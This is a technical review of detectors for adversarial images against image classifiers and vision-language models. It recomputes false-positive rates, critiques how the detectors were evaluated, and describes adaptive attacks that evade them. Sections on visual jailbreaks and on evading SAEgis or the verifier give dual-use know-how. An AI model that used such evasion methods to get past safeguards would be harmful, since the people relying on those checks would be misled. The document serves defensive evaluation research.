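Shen and colleagues ran the rival detectors with default settings, so some of Falcon's lead may come from how those detectors were set up. Results for the same detector can differ widely between papers. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) lists a rate of 98.1% for feature squeezing against C&W on CIFAR-10, while Shen and colleagues measured 5.6%. Differences in attack settings, squeezing settings and false-positive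 rate could all contribute.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report detection rates between 97% and 100% for their detector, which compares a classifier with a copy retrained on compressed images. They chose the threshold so that every clean image passed, apparently using the same images on which they then tested the detector, so the FPR of zero results from that choice. They also counted every altered image as adversarial. The CIFAR-10 classifier still correctly classified 62.7% of the images altered by one of their attacks, so many of the detections were of failed attacks.

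Shen and colleagues describe Falcon's threshold as a constant 0.5, but they presumably reset it for each dataset, since a single constant would hardly produce an FPR of exactly 5.00% on photographs and faces alike. The table's 93.8% detection rate for AutoAttack on ImageNet-1000 is also hard to reconcile with another of their experiments on that dataset. When Falcon used only the label change, it flagged 5.28% of clean images and caught 88.7% of AutoAttack images. A label change adds 1 to the full score, so every image whose label changes outranks every image whose label doesn't. At a 5% FPR, the full score can therefore flag only some of the images whose labels change, and it should catch at most 88.7% of AutoAttack images. The two figures may come from separate runs with different images or noise.

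### Commercial services and unfamiliar images

Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon on image-recognition services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. They trained it on ImageNet-1000 and tested it on photographs from categories outside that set. Across the six services and four attacks, Falcon caught between 78% and 96% of the adversarial images at a 5% FPR. Randomised smoothing caught between 59% and 76%, with an FPR of 11% to 15%. On Baidu's service, it took about 700 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for Falcon.

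These rates come from only 100 test images. If a detector catches 78 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 69% to 85%, and for 96 of 100 it is 90% to 98%. The false-positive rate is less certain in relative terms because it is based on just five wrongly flagged clean images, and the true rate could be about 2% to 11%. For a service with a million inputs a day, that range means 20,000 to 110,000 false alarms. The false-positive rate was also exactly 5% on all six services, which suggests that Shen and colleagues set the threshold separately for each service, using the same images on which they measured the rate.

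Falcon learns what fine detail looks like from its training images, so it may work poorly on a different kind of picture. To check this, Shen and colleagues trained it separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four, using AutoAttack at a 5% FPR. ImageNet-10 contains ten ImageNet categories, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. The table shows the detection rates.

| Trained on | Tested on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-1000 | CelebA |
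|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 72% | 59% | 6% |
| ImageNet-10 | 86% | 95% | 82% | 9% |
| ImageNet-1000 | 84% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| CelebA | 10% | 16% | 7% | 91% |

When trained on one set of object images and tested on another, Falcon detected at least 59% of adversarial examples. Between objects and faces, it detected 6% to 34%, and most of these rates are barely better than flagging 5% of images at random. Shen and colleagues attribute the 34% to the people who appear in some ImageNet photographs. A bank that wants to protect face recognition would therefore have to train Falcon on faces. Even the low rates in the table depend on resetting the threshold with clean images of the new kind. With the old threshold, the FPR could change too.

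### Attackers who know about Falcon

The first of the three adaptive attacks changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, where Falcon adds little noise. Falcon's rates hardly changed. This is a weak test because the attacker leaves most of the image unchanged and gets no information from the detector's score.

The second attack adds three terms to the attacker's usual loss: the distance between Falcon's noise and the attacker's change, σ, and the difference between the classifier's outputs with and without the noise. With PGD and a budget of 8/255, Falcon detected 66.5% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 60.5% on ImageNet-1000, at a 5% FPR. In the harder setting, where Falcon was trained on only ten of ImageNet's categories, the detection rate was 52.9%.

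The attack may be weaker than it looks because its published formula adds σ, the difference between the answers, and the distance with the same sign. An attacker wants the first two to be small but the distance to be large, because Falcon succeeds when its noise lands where the attacker's change is. Whether the search minimizes or maximizes the total, it moves at least one term in the wrong direction. If the code follows the formula, detection rates under a well-built attack could be much lower than reported.

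The third attack, Orthogonal-PGD, is a published method for breaking detectors. One version takes each step against whichever of the two, classifier or detector, the image doesn't yet fool. The other chooses steps that make progress against one without undoing progress against the other. On ImageNet-1000 and at the same budget, the rates were:

| Detector | FPR | Stepwise version | Orthogonal version |
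|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 5.0% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 10.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| CNet | 5.0% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| MIAED | 5.0% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| MagNet | 5.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This comparison omits A2D and BEYOND, one of the strongest rivals in the static tests. It lists MIAED at a 5% FPR, although Shen and colleagues say the detector cannot be tuned to that rate.

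Falcon's 66.5% on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high beside the 38.8% that Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier reached at the same budget and FPR, since the verifier had trained against adaptive attacks and Falcon has not. Falcon's AUC also fell only from 0.914 to 0.875 when the budget grew more than ninefold, which should have made evasion far easier. These results may reflect a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed until they worked out why. Shen and colleagues don't report the kind of check proposed in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which would show whether the attack can steer Falcon's score at all. Until someone runs one, 60% to 66% is best read as an upper limit on what Falcon catches when the attacker knows about it.

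### A detector built on 51 image statistics

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detect adversarial images without using the classifier under attack. They reduce each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe how the image's energy divides between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier then labels the image as adversarial or normal. They tried three, including a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

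When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%. Yang and colleagues don't report FPRs, but half of the images in their test sets were adversarial, so accuracy and F1 determine the FPR. For the SVM on fast-gradient images, an accuracy of 97.80% and an F1 of 97.85 imply an FPR of about 4% and almost no missed adversarial images. XGBoost made so few errors that its FPR can't have been above 1% for any of the four attacks.

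Accuracy dropped to between 86% and 90% when detectors trained on C&W images were tested on a new attack, using DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images. XGBoost's 89.8% could mean that it missed about a fifth of the adversarial images, flagged about a fifth of the clean ones, or made a mixture of both errors. Its AUC was still 99.25%, so its scores separated clean and adversarial images almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A defender who hasn't seen the new attack has no examples of it for correcting the threshold.

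Yang and colleagues also compare their detector with A2D, for which they report 91.75% accuracy and an F1 of 89.3 on fast-gradient images. If half the test images were adversarial, that accuracy would give an F1 of at least 91, so A2D's figures probably come from a different mix of images. Their proof that a straight line can separate adversarial from clean images in the space of the 51 numbers covers only one image and its own altered version, while a detector needs a single line that works for all images. None of their experiments includes an attacker who tries to keep the 51 numbers normal.

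### Detectors for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in words. An altered image can make it describe something that isn't there or, in a visual jailbreak, comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Yang and colleagues tested their 51 statistics on visual jailbreak images, and detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a budget of 16/255 to 98.2% when the attacker had no limit.

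Several detectors designed for these models reuse ideas from image classification. MirrorCheck, from 2024, generates a new picture from the model's caption and compares it with the original, much as CNet does with a label. PIP, also from 2024, prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and trains an SVM on the model's attention pattern.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector that uses a vision-language model's internal activity. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's internal values with a few active features from a long list, in this case 64 at a time out of 32,768. The developers compared 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and kept the 256 features whose activity rose most on the adversarial images. An image's score is the average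 number of these features active in each small region. The strongest version averages the scores from three places in the model.

The developers set the threshold on 100 separate clean images, aiming for an FPR of 2%. They then tested on 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, using three attacks that change how the model describes a picture. They report precision and detection rate, and these give the actual FPR:

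FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

When the test images were of the same kind as those used to build the detector, the three-place version caught 91% to 100% of adversarial images, with an FPR between 0% and about 5%. When they were of a different kind, it caught 90% to 100%, but the FPR ranged from about 1% to 22%. The highest FPR came from a detector built on medical images and tested on ordinary photographs, where it flagged 22 of the 100 clean photographs. The same threshold gave an FPR of 2% on another kind of image.

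The two rival methods failed differently under the same kind of shift. One compares the model's full internal values with the averages for clean and adversarial images. When built on medical images and tested on everyday photographs, it flagged 96 of 100 clean images, even when it combined values from several places in the model. The other, PIP, kept its false-positive rate at about 2% but caught only 28 of 100 adversarial images.

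SAEgis detected adversarial images more reliably when the attack was new than when the images were new. With features chosen using an older attack, it caught at least 90% of images from two newer attacks, although a version that used only one place in the model caught as few as 28%. All these tests used static attacks. The developers didn't test an adaptive attack, which could add a term to its objective to keep the 256 features' activations low.

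## A Fourier detector and the effect of perturbation size

In the 2026 comparison, all eight detectors caught more C&W images than AutoAttack images on ImageNet-1000 and CIFAR-10. Five years earlier, a German group had found the opposite with a much simpler detector, which caught almost every AutoAttack image but did no better than chance on C&W images. The two attacks differ mainly in how much they change an image. AutoAttack tends to use most of the change it is allowed, while C&W minimizes the change needed to fool the classifier. Some detectors pick up traces that grow with the size of the change, and others work best when the change is small.

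### Looking for waves in the image

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) presented a simple detector in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They chose AutoAttack because RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses it to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In June 2021, the top-ranked classifier had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. They proposed leaving the classifier unchanged and rejecting the altered images.

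Their detector relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing and direction. For a single row of N pixels, the strength of the wave that repeats k times along the row is |F(k)|, where

F(k) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

and xₙ is the value of the nth pixel. Suppose a patch of sky has four pixels in a row with the value 100, and an attacker changes them to 103, 97, 103 and 97. The fastest wave alternates between plus and minus, so its strength is 103 − 97 + 103 − 97 = 12, up from 0. On a row of 32 pixels, the same change of 3 steps per pixel gives a strength of 96. A person would hardly see it, but in the transform all the small changes add up in one number. Real photographs already contain waves of every spacing, so the contrast is weaker than in this example.

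A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such strengths, 1,024 for each colour. Lorenz and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to use these numbers to tell clean images from altered ones. This version needs only the image. A second version applies the same transform to the values in the classifier's inner layers.

### Recovering the missing false-positive rates

Lorenz and colleagues reported a "detection accuracy" of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet for the version that needs only the image. These are detection rates. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but the number of false alarms can be calculated from its miss rates and F1 scores.

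All the miss rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which fits a test set with 300 altered images. On ImageNet, the detector caught 298 of them and had an F1 of 87.1%, which implies about 86 false alarms (596 / 0.871 − 596 − 2). If the test set also contained 300 clean images, the FPR was about 29%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 11 false alarms, or an FPR of about 4%.

The group then tried the detector on other attacks in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022). One was DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and steps towards it until the label changes. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates recovered in the same way.

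| Attack | Altered images caught | Clean images flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 5% |
| PGD | 100% | 10% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 8% |
| DeepFool | 47% | 42% |
| C&W | 57% | 56% |

The false-positive rate differs between rows, presumably because Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, as they had in the earlier paper. If so, even a detector trained on C&W images did no better than chance. Its 43% miss rate makes it look better than that, because a detector that flags clean and altered images equally often still catches some attacks.

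The detector also raised many false alarms when the photographs were more varied. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, it caught 89% of AutoAttack images but also flagged about 34% of clean ones. On the same pictures, the version that uses the classifier's inner layers caught 299 of 300 AutoAttack images with one false alarm. But against DeepFool, it flagged 48% of both the altered and the clean images.

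Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", since a simple detector stops it, and that RobustBench may be a poor guide to robustness in practice. This is a fair point about an attacker who runs AutoAttack unchanged. But robust accuracy at 8/255 is meant to cover every change up to that size, including the small ones this detector misses.

AutoAttack itself contains an attack of that kind. It runs four attacks and passes an image to the next one only if the previous one failed. The first is a version of PGD, which rarely fails against an undefended classifier, so nearly all the AutoAttack images in these tests were probably PGD images. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately in their earlier paper, with a simpler classifier in place of the random forest, the F1 on CIFAR-10 was 94 and 91 for the two versions of PGD. It was 64 for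 Square Attack, which works without gradients, and 60 for FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Both scores are below the 67 that a detector would get by flagging every image.

### The same attack with smaller budgets

DeepFool and C&W differ from AutoAttack in more than perturbation size, so running one attack with several budgets is a cleaner test of the effect of size. Lorenz and colleagues did this with AutoAttack, using budgets from 8/255 down to 0.5/255. The table gives percentages for the detector that needs only the image, with the implied false-positive rates.

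| Budget | CIFAR-10: classifier fooled | Caught | Clean flagged | ImageNet: classifier fooled | Caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 99 | 29 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 99.7 | 13 | 100 | 91 | 45 |
| 2/255 | 93 | 95 | 28 | 100 | 72 | 67 |
| 1/255 | 50 | 77 | 41 | 99.9 | 56 | 55 |
| 0.5/255 | 12 | 53 | 41 | 97 | 58 | 55 |

Smaller changes are harder to detect on both datasets. They also fool the classifier much less often on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. Lorenz and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate to get the share of attacks that fool the classifier and escape detection. On CIFAR-10, that share peaks at 11% with a change of 1/255, because the detector catches more of the larger changes and smaller ones fool the classifier less often. On ImageNet the attacker faces little trade-off, because a change of 1/255 still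 fools the classifier almost every time. The detector misses 44% of those images and flags clean images at nearly the same rate as altered ones.

This combined measure does not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would get a perfect score of zero. The perturbation budgets also have a practical minimum, because ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour and saving an image rounds away any change smaller than half a level.

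### A one-number model of detectability

The rows of that table have different false-positive rates, which makes them hard to compare. To compare them, suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, and altering the images shifts this curve upwards by d standard deviations without changing its width. To get an FPR of 5%, the defender sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. The detector then catches a share Φ(d − 1.645) of the altered images, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

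| Shift d | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 0.998 |

Most of the improvement happens between d = 1 and d = 3, so tripling the shift can turn a poor detector into a good one.

The model can also be used to calculate d from a detection rate and a false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, d is about 0.3 at a budget of 0.5/255, 1.0 at 1/255, 2.2 at 2/255 and 3.8 at 4/255, so it roughly doubles or triples each time the budget doubles. At a common FPR of 5%, the detector would catch about 9%, 25%, 71% and 99% of the adversarial images at these budgets. On ImageNet, it would catch about 92% at 8/255, 44% at 4/255 and 7% at 2/255, where it does little better than flagging 5% of images at random. These are rough estimates, since real scores don't follow perfect bell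 curves and each rate comes from 300 images.

There is a simple reason for the shift to grow with the budget. Imagine a detector that knew the attacker's exact pattern and measured how much of it each image contains. If the ordinary variation between images behaved like random noise of size s in every pixel, the shift would be

d = ‖δ‖₂ / s

where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the attacker's change. Doubling every pixel change doubles the length and so doubles d. No real detector knows the pattern, and a detector that measures only the total amount of extra noise loses small changes even faster.

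*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) treats an image as a matrix and splits it into layers ordered by strength. The strongest layers hold most of the picture. The detector adds up the squared strengths of the weakest layers, where a little extra noise makes a big relative difference. Because the strengths are squared, the score shifts in proportion to the square of the perturbation size ε, so halving a small perturbation cuts the shift to a quarter. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 90% of fast-gradient images on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 3/255 and 8/255), but it failed at 0.0001.

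In Kumar's results, though, larger changes were not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell to about 80% at a budget of 0.3. On MNIST, the detector caught every image at every budget from 0.01 to 0.3, but the weakest layers of those digits are almost empty. This is probably because of the black border that also explained Hendrycks and Gimpel's perfect MNIST results.

### More pixels, larger total changes

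The ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget allows grows with the number n of pixel values:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε × √n

When each value in an image can change by up to 8/255, the whole perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. The C&W perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's re-test had an average length of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the maximum allowed for AutoAttack on that dataset.

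If the perturbation's length matters, the same per-pixel budget should be easier to detect in larger images. Lorenz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs and celebrity faces at three sizes. The table shows the results for the detector that needs only the image, against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Width and height in pixels | Longest allowed change | ImageNet: caught | Clean flagged (implied) | Faces: caught | Clean flagged (implied) |
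|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.7 | 89% | 34% | 78% | 33% |
| 64 | 3.5 | 96% | 39% | 94% | 29% |
| 128 | 7.0 | 99% | 33% | 100% | 15% |

Detection improves with image size in both cases, although more slowly than the formula predicts. On ImageNet, d rises from about 1.6 to 2.0 and then 2.9, while the allowed perturbation length doubles at each step. Detection of DeepFool and C&W stays close to chance at all three sizes, which makes sense because these attacks don't need a longer perturbation when the image has more pixels. Results at 8/255 on large photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector finds small perturbations.

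### Training at one size and testing at another

A trained detector's performance depends on the size of the perturbations in its training data. Metzen and colleagues' detectors worked on perturbations larger than those they were trained on, but not on smaller ones.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) ran a more detailed version of this test in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*. They altered face photographs with the fast gradient sign attack at six budgets, trained a detector on each, and tested every detector at all six. The table shows the percentage of altered faces each detector caught, with budgets in units of 1/255.

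| Trained at | Tested at 15 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 54 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 95 | 87 | 27 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 62 | 53 | 53 |

The top four rows show the pattern. The detector trained at 15/255 caught every face at that budget and none at 5/255, while the one trained at 3/255 caught nearly everything from 3/255 upwards. A defender who trains on large changes to get a good score can therefore miss attacks that use smaller ones. But the last two rows show that training fails when the changes are too small. The detector trained at 2/255 missed every face at its own budget, and the one trained at 1/255 missed nearly everything at 10/255 and 15/255.

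The table gives no false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time at a perturbation size of 5/255, so most of these faces probably didn't fool the face-recognition system. The numbers measure how well a detector detects traces of one crude attack, which is easier than stopping attacks that work.

Small perturbations can be detectable even when a detector trained on them fails. In a test with ten ImageNet categories, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 400, on the 0 to 255 scale, and it did no better than chance. A detector trained with a budget of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the perturbations of size 400.

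### How well people notice the changes

Pixel changes of 8/255 are often described as imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested this with 330 people. Each person saw 50 bird images of 224 × 224 pixels and said whether each had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw an example of a clean image and one altered by 8/255, then another clean image beside one altered by 1/255.

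People spotted more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and more than half of those at 4/255, but did poorly on the smaller changes. It helped that they knew some images were altered, had seen what to look for, and could compare versions of the same bird, which someone checking uploads can't do. Redgrave and Czajka's text also doesn't include how often people flagged the originals, so the 80% can't be compared with a detector's rate at a fixed FPR.

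In the same paper, changes of at most 1/255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean bird images from 73.7% to 0.15%, so larger changes could hardly lower it further. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images. When attackers could see the model's inner workings, their success rate against convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as the maximum change grew from 2/255 to 32/255.

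An attacker targeting an undefended classifier has no reason to make a change that people or a Fourier detector would notice. A more robust classifier would force the attacker to make larger changes, which is one argument for combining it with a Fourier detector.

### Detectors that work best on small changes

The Fourier detector and Kumar's detector look for a statistical trace that the adversarial change leaves in the image, which might be called an artefact signal. Other detectors use a boundary signal, based on how close the image lies to the classifier's decision boundary. The boundary signal is often strongest for the smallest successful changes.

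A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a clean image lies 1.0 from the boundary, on the "cat" side. An attack that makes the smallest possible change moves it 1.01, to 0.01 past the boundary on the "truck" side. If the detector adds random noise that typically moves an image by 0.3 along this line, the altered image's label flips back to "cat" in 49% of trials. The clean image's label flips in fewer than one trial in 2,000, so the detector can easily tell the two apart.

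If the attacker instead moves the image 2.0, it lands 1.0 past the boundary, as far from it as the clean image was on the other side, and its label flips just as rarely. A boundary test can no longer detect the attack. But the change is twice as large, which gives an artefact detector twice the shift to measure.

The results from Shen and colleagues agree with this, since Falcon's label-change test did better against C&W than against PGD. But not all of the eight detectors measure distance from the boundary. CNet also works best on small changes, but that is because small changes make the mismatch with its generated image clearer.

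*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses two scores. The first comes from small networks, trained only on clean images, that try to rebuild the classifier's inner values from its last layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest tampering. The second score measures how much the classifier's answer changes, compared with its inner values, when the image is slightly transformed. It gives more weight to images on which the classifier is uncertain, which tend to lie near the decision boundary. As the perturbation budget grows, the first score generally gets better at detecting attacks and the second often gets worse.

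A static attack that makes a small change leaves the input detectably close to the boundary, while one that makes a large change leaves a stronger trace. Adding the two scores, as Yun and colleagues do, should therefore cover a wider range of perturbation sizes than either score alone.

Size can also affect the false-positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports results for a detector that checks whether an image's margin is large enough to rule out an attack of a given size. On MNIST, the detector's false-positive rate is under 3% when that size is at most 0.2, and 80% when it is 3.0.

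### When a larger budget helps the attacker hide

All these results concern attackers who ignore the detector. A larger budget never hurts an attacker who knows about the detector, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. As the budget grows, the share of images on which the best possible attack fools the classifier and escapes the detector stays the same or rises. The same detector's detection rate may therefore rise with ε under a static attack and fall under an adaptive one.

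A quick way to check an adaptive test is to increase the perturbation budget. If the detector then seems to resist the attack better, the attack is probably failing to use the larger budget.

Shen and colleagues ran such a sweep on Falcon with two of their adaptive attacks. The table shows Falcon's AUC.

| Budget | Attack with added loss terms | Orthogonal-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.914 | 0.922 |
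| 16/255 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| 25/255 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| 75/255 | 0.875 | 0.880 |

The AUC falls as the perturbation budget grows, as expected, but only slowly, even though a budget of 75/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 29% of the full scale. Shen and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that Falcon copes with large budgets, but weak attacks could also explain it.

In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, an attacker could evade the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 by making larger changes that were still invisible. On larger photographs, the people in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed most changes of 8/255, so an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer cannot increase the changes as much. If a service labels uploads automatically, with no reviewer, the attacker can make the change as large as needed to evade the detector.

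## A detector trained against attackers who know about it

A defender can respond to informed attackers by training the detector on attacks that try to evade it. Metzen and colleagues did this in 2017. Their attacker maximised a weighted sum

(1 − σ) × (classifier's loss) + σ × (detector's loss)

where a larger σ puts more effort into fooling the detector. A detector trained only on static attacks did well at some values of σ but fell close to chance at 0.3 and 0.4. To harden it, Metzen and colleagues generated new adversarial images for every training batch, each time with a random σ, so the detector kept meeting attacks on its current version.

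The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in November 2026 applies the same idea at a perturbation budget of 8/255, eight times the budget Metzen and colleagues used. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report its detection rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, which makes it one of the better-documented attempts.

### Training the verifier

The classifier stays fixed throughout. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare the network activity caused by genuine images of the class with that caused by adversarial images aimed at it. They call the pattern that separates the two an activation signature. The attacks used for training have to make the classifier choose the target class, get a low score from the verifier and cause network activity similar to that of the target class.

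The verifier learns to recognise these images. A second training goal, called distillation, teaches it to reproduce the classifier's outputs on clean images, so the two networks usually agree. After training, the detector doesn't use the signatures, and an image's score is one minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's answer.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier is right 85.7% of the time and the classifier 93.4%. Users still get the classifier's answers, but the verifier's lower accuracy limits the detector. On at least 7.7% of clean images, the classifier is right and the verifier prefers another class. The verifier then gives the classifier's answer a probability of at most 0.5, so the image scores at least 0.5. With one threshold for all classes, a detector that may flag only 5% of clean images has to let some of these through, so its threshold can't be below 0.5. An attacker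 who gets the classifier to call an altered cat a truck may therefore avoid detection by making "truck" just a plausible second choice for the verifier.

### Detection rates under adaptive attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on STL-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but larger images and fewer labelled examples. Each test used 2,000 clean images and 1,000 successful adversarial ones, and they averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows the results when the attacker targets each detector directly, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages, and the TPR is at a 5% FPR.

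| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUC | TPR | SVHN: AUC | TPR | STL-10: AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1 | 38.8 | 80.8 | 41.7 | 79.9 | 46.9 |
| Confidence | 2.7 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Energy | 1.9 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Activation patterns | 3.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

The verifier missed more than half of the attacks on every dataset. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 21.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 29% on STL-10. At a 5% false positive rate, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs on CIFAR-10, which was 5.6 percentage points. The detection rate was about 8 points higher on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, which is more than that standard deviation, but this difference is based on only three runs.

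The verifier caught slightly more, 42.8% on CIFAR-10, with the per-class thresholds it would use in practice. Part of that gain comes from flagging slightly more than 5% of clean images.

### Why the four older scores fail

The simplest of the older scores is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it chose. The detector flags images with low confidence. But an attack can raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, so fooling the classifier and evading the detector are nearly the same task. A defender could flag unusually high confidence instead, but an informed attacker would then aim for an ordinary value.

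The energy score uses the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, before it converts them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the logit for class i. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a two-class classifier gives one image logits of 10 and 4 and another 7 and 1, its confidence is 99.8% for both, but the energies are about −10 and −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses this extra information to find pictures unlike the training data, such as house numbers sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. An attacker can push the logits up, though, and on CIFAR-10 the energy score did no better than confidence.

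Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal values lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much those values usually vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* to catch 95.8% of static C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% FPR. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a simpler version that ignores correlations between the values, and it caught no adaptive attacks, with an AUC of 0.6%. The simplification may explain some of the drop, but it can hardly explain an AUC that low, which requires an attack that actively makes images look normal.

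The last score comes from a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations. On STL-10 it had the highest AUC of the four, 37%, but detected no adversarial examples at a 5% FPR.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* had already attacked the confidence and Mahalanobis scores directly in 2020, on the task of detecting unfamiliar images, and both scores failed at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

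### An AUC of 64.5% and a detection rate of 2.7%

The verifier did much worse on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 instead of the ℓ∞ budget. At a 5% FPR it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, less than the 5% that flagging 5% of images at random would have caught, although its overall AUC of 64.5% was better than chance.

Both figures can be true because the AUC is an average, taken over all adversarial images, of the share of clean images that score lower. The 2.7% of attacks above the threshold score higher than at least 95% of clean images and contribute about 2.6 points to the AUC. The remaining 97.3% contribute the other 62 points, so on average each scores higher than about 64% of clean images. The typical attack scores higher than most clean images, but it would have to score higher than 95% of them to be caught.

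The verifier's lower accuracy on clean images probably explains this pattern. On most clean images the two networks agree and the score is low, so an attack can easily score higher. But the highest scores come mostly from clean images on which the networks disagree, and an attack only has to score below those. If the attacks all scored near their average rank, a defender would have to flag about 36% of clean images to catch them, or 360,000 a day in a service that receives a million clean images daily.

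*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate (FPR) that the defender could tolerate. The published rates don't give this area exactly, but they put bounds on it, because the detection rate can't fall as the FPR rises. The next table shows the area up to a 5% FPR as a share of a perfect detector's area.

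| Attack on the verifier, CIFAR-10 | Full AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Bounded area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 79.1% | 38.8% | 17% to 35% |
| ℓ2 budget of 3.0 | 64.5% | 2.7% | at most 2.7% |
| Any attack, random flagging | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The ℓ2 result is about halfway between the ℓ∞ result and random flagging by full AUC, but practically the same as random flagging by bounded area.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar case in 2021 in membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. One well-known method was right 60% of the time on a balanced test but did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

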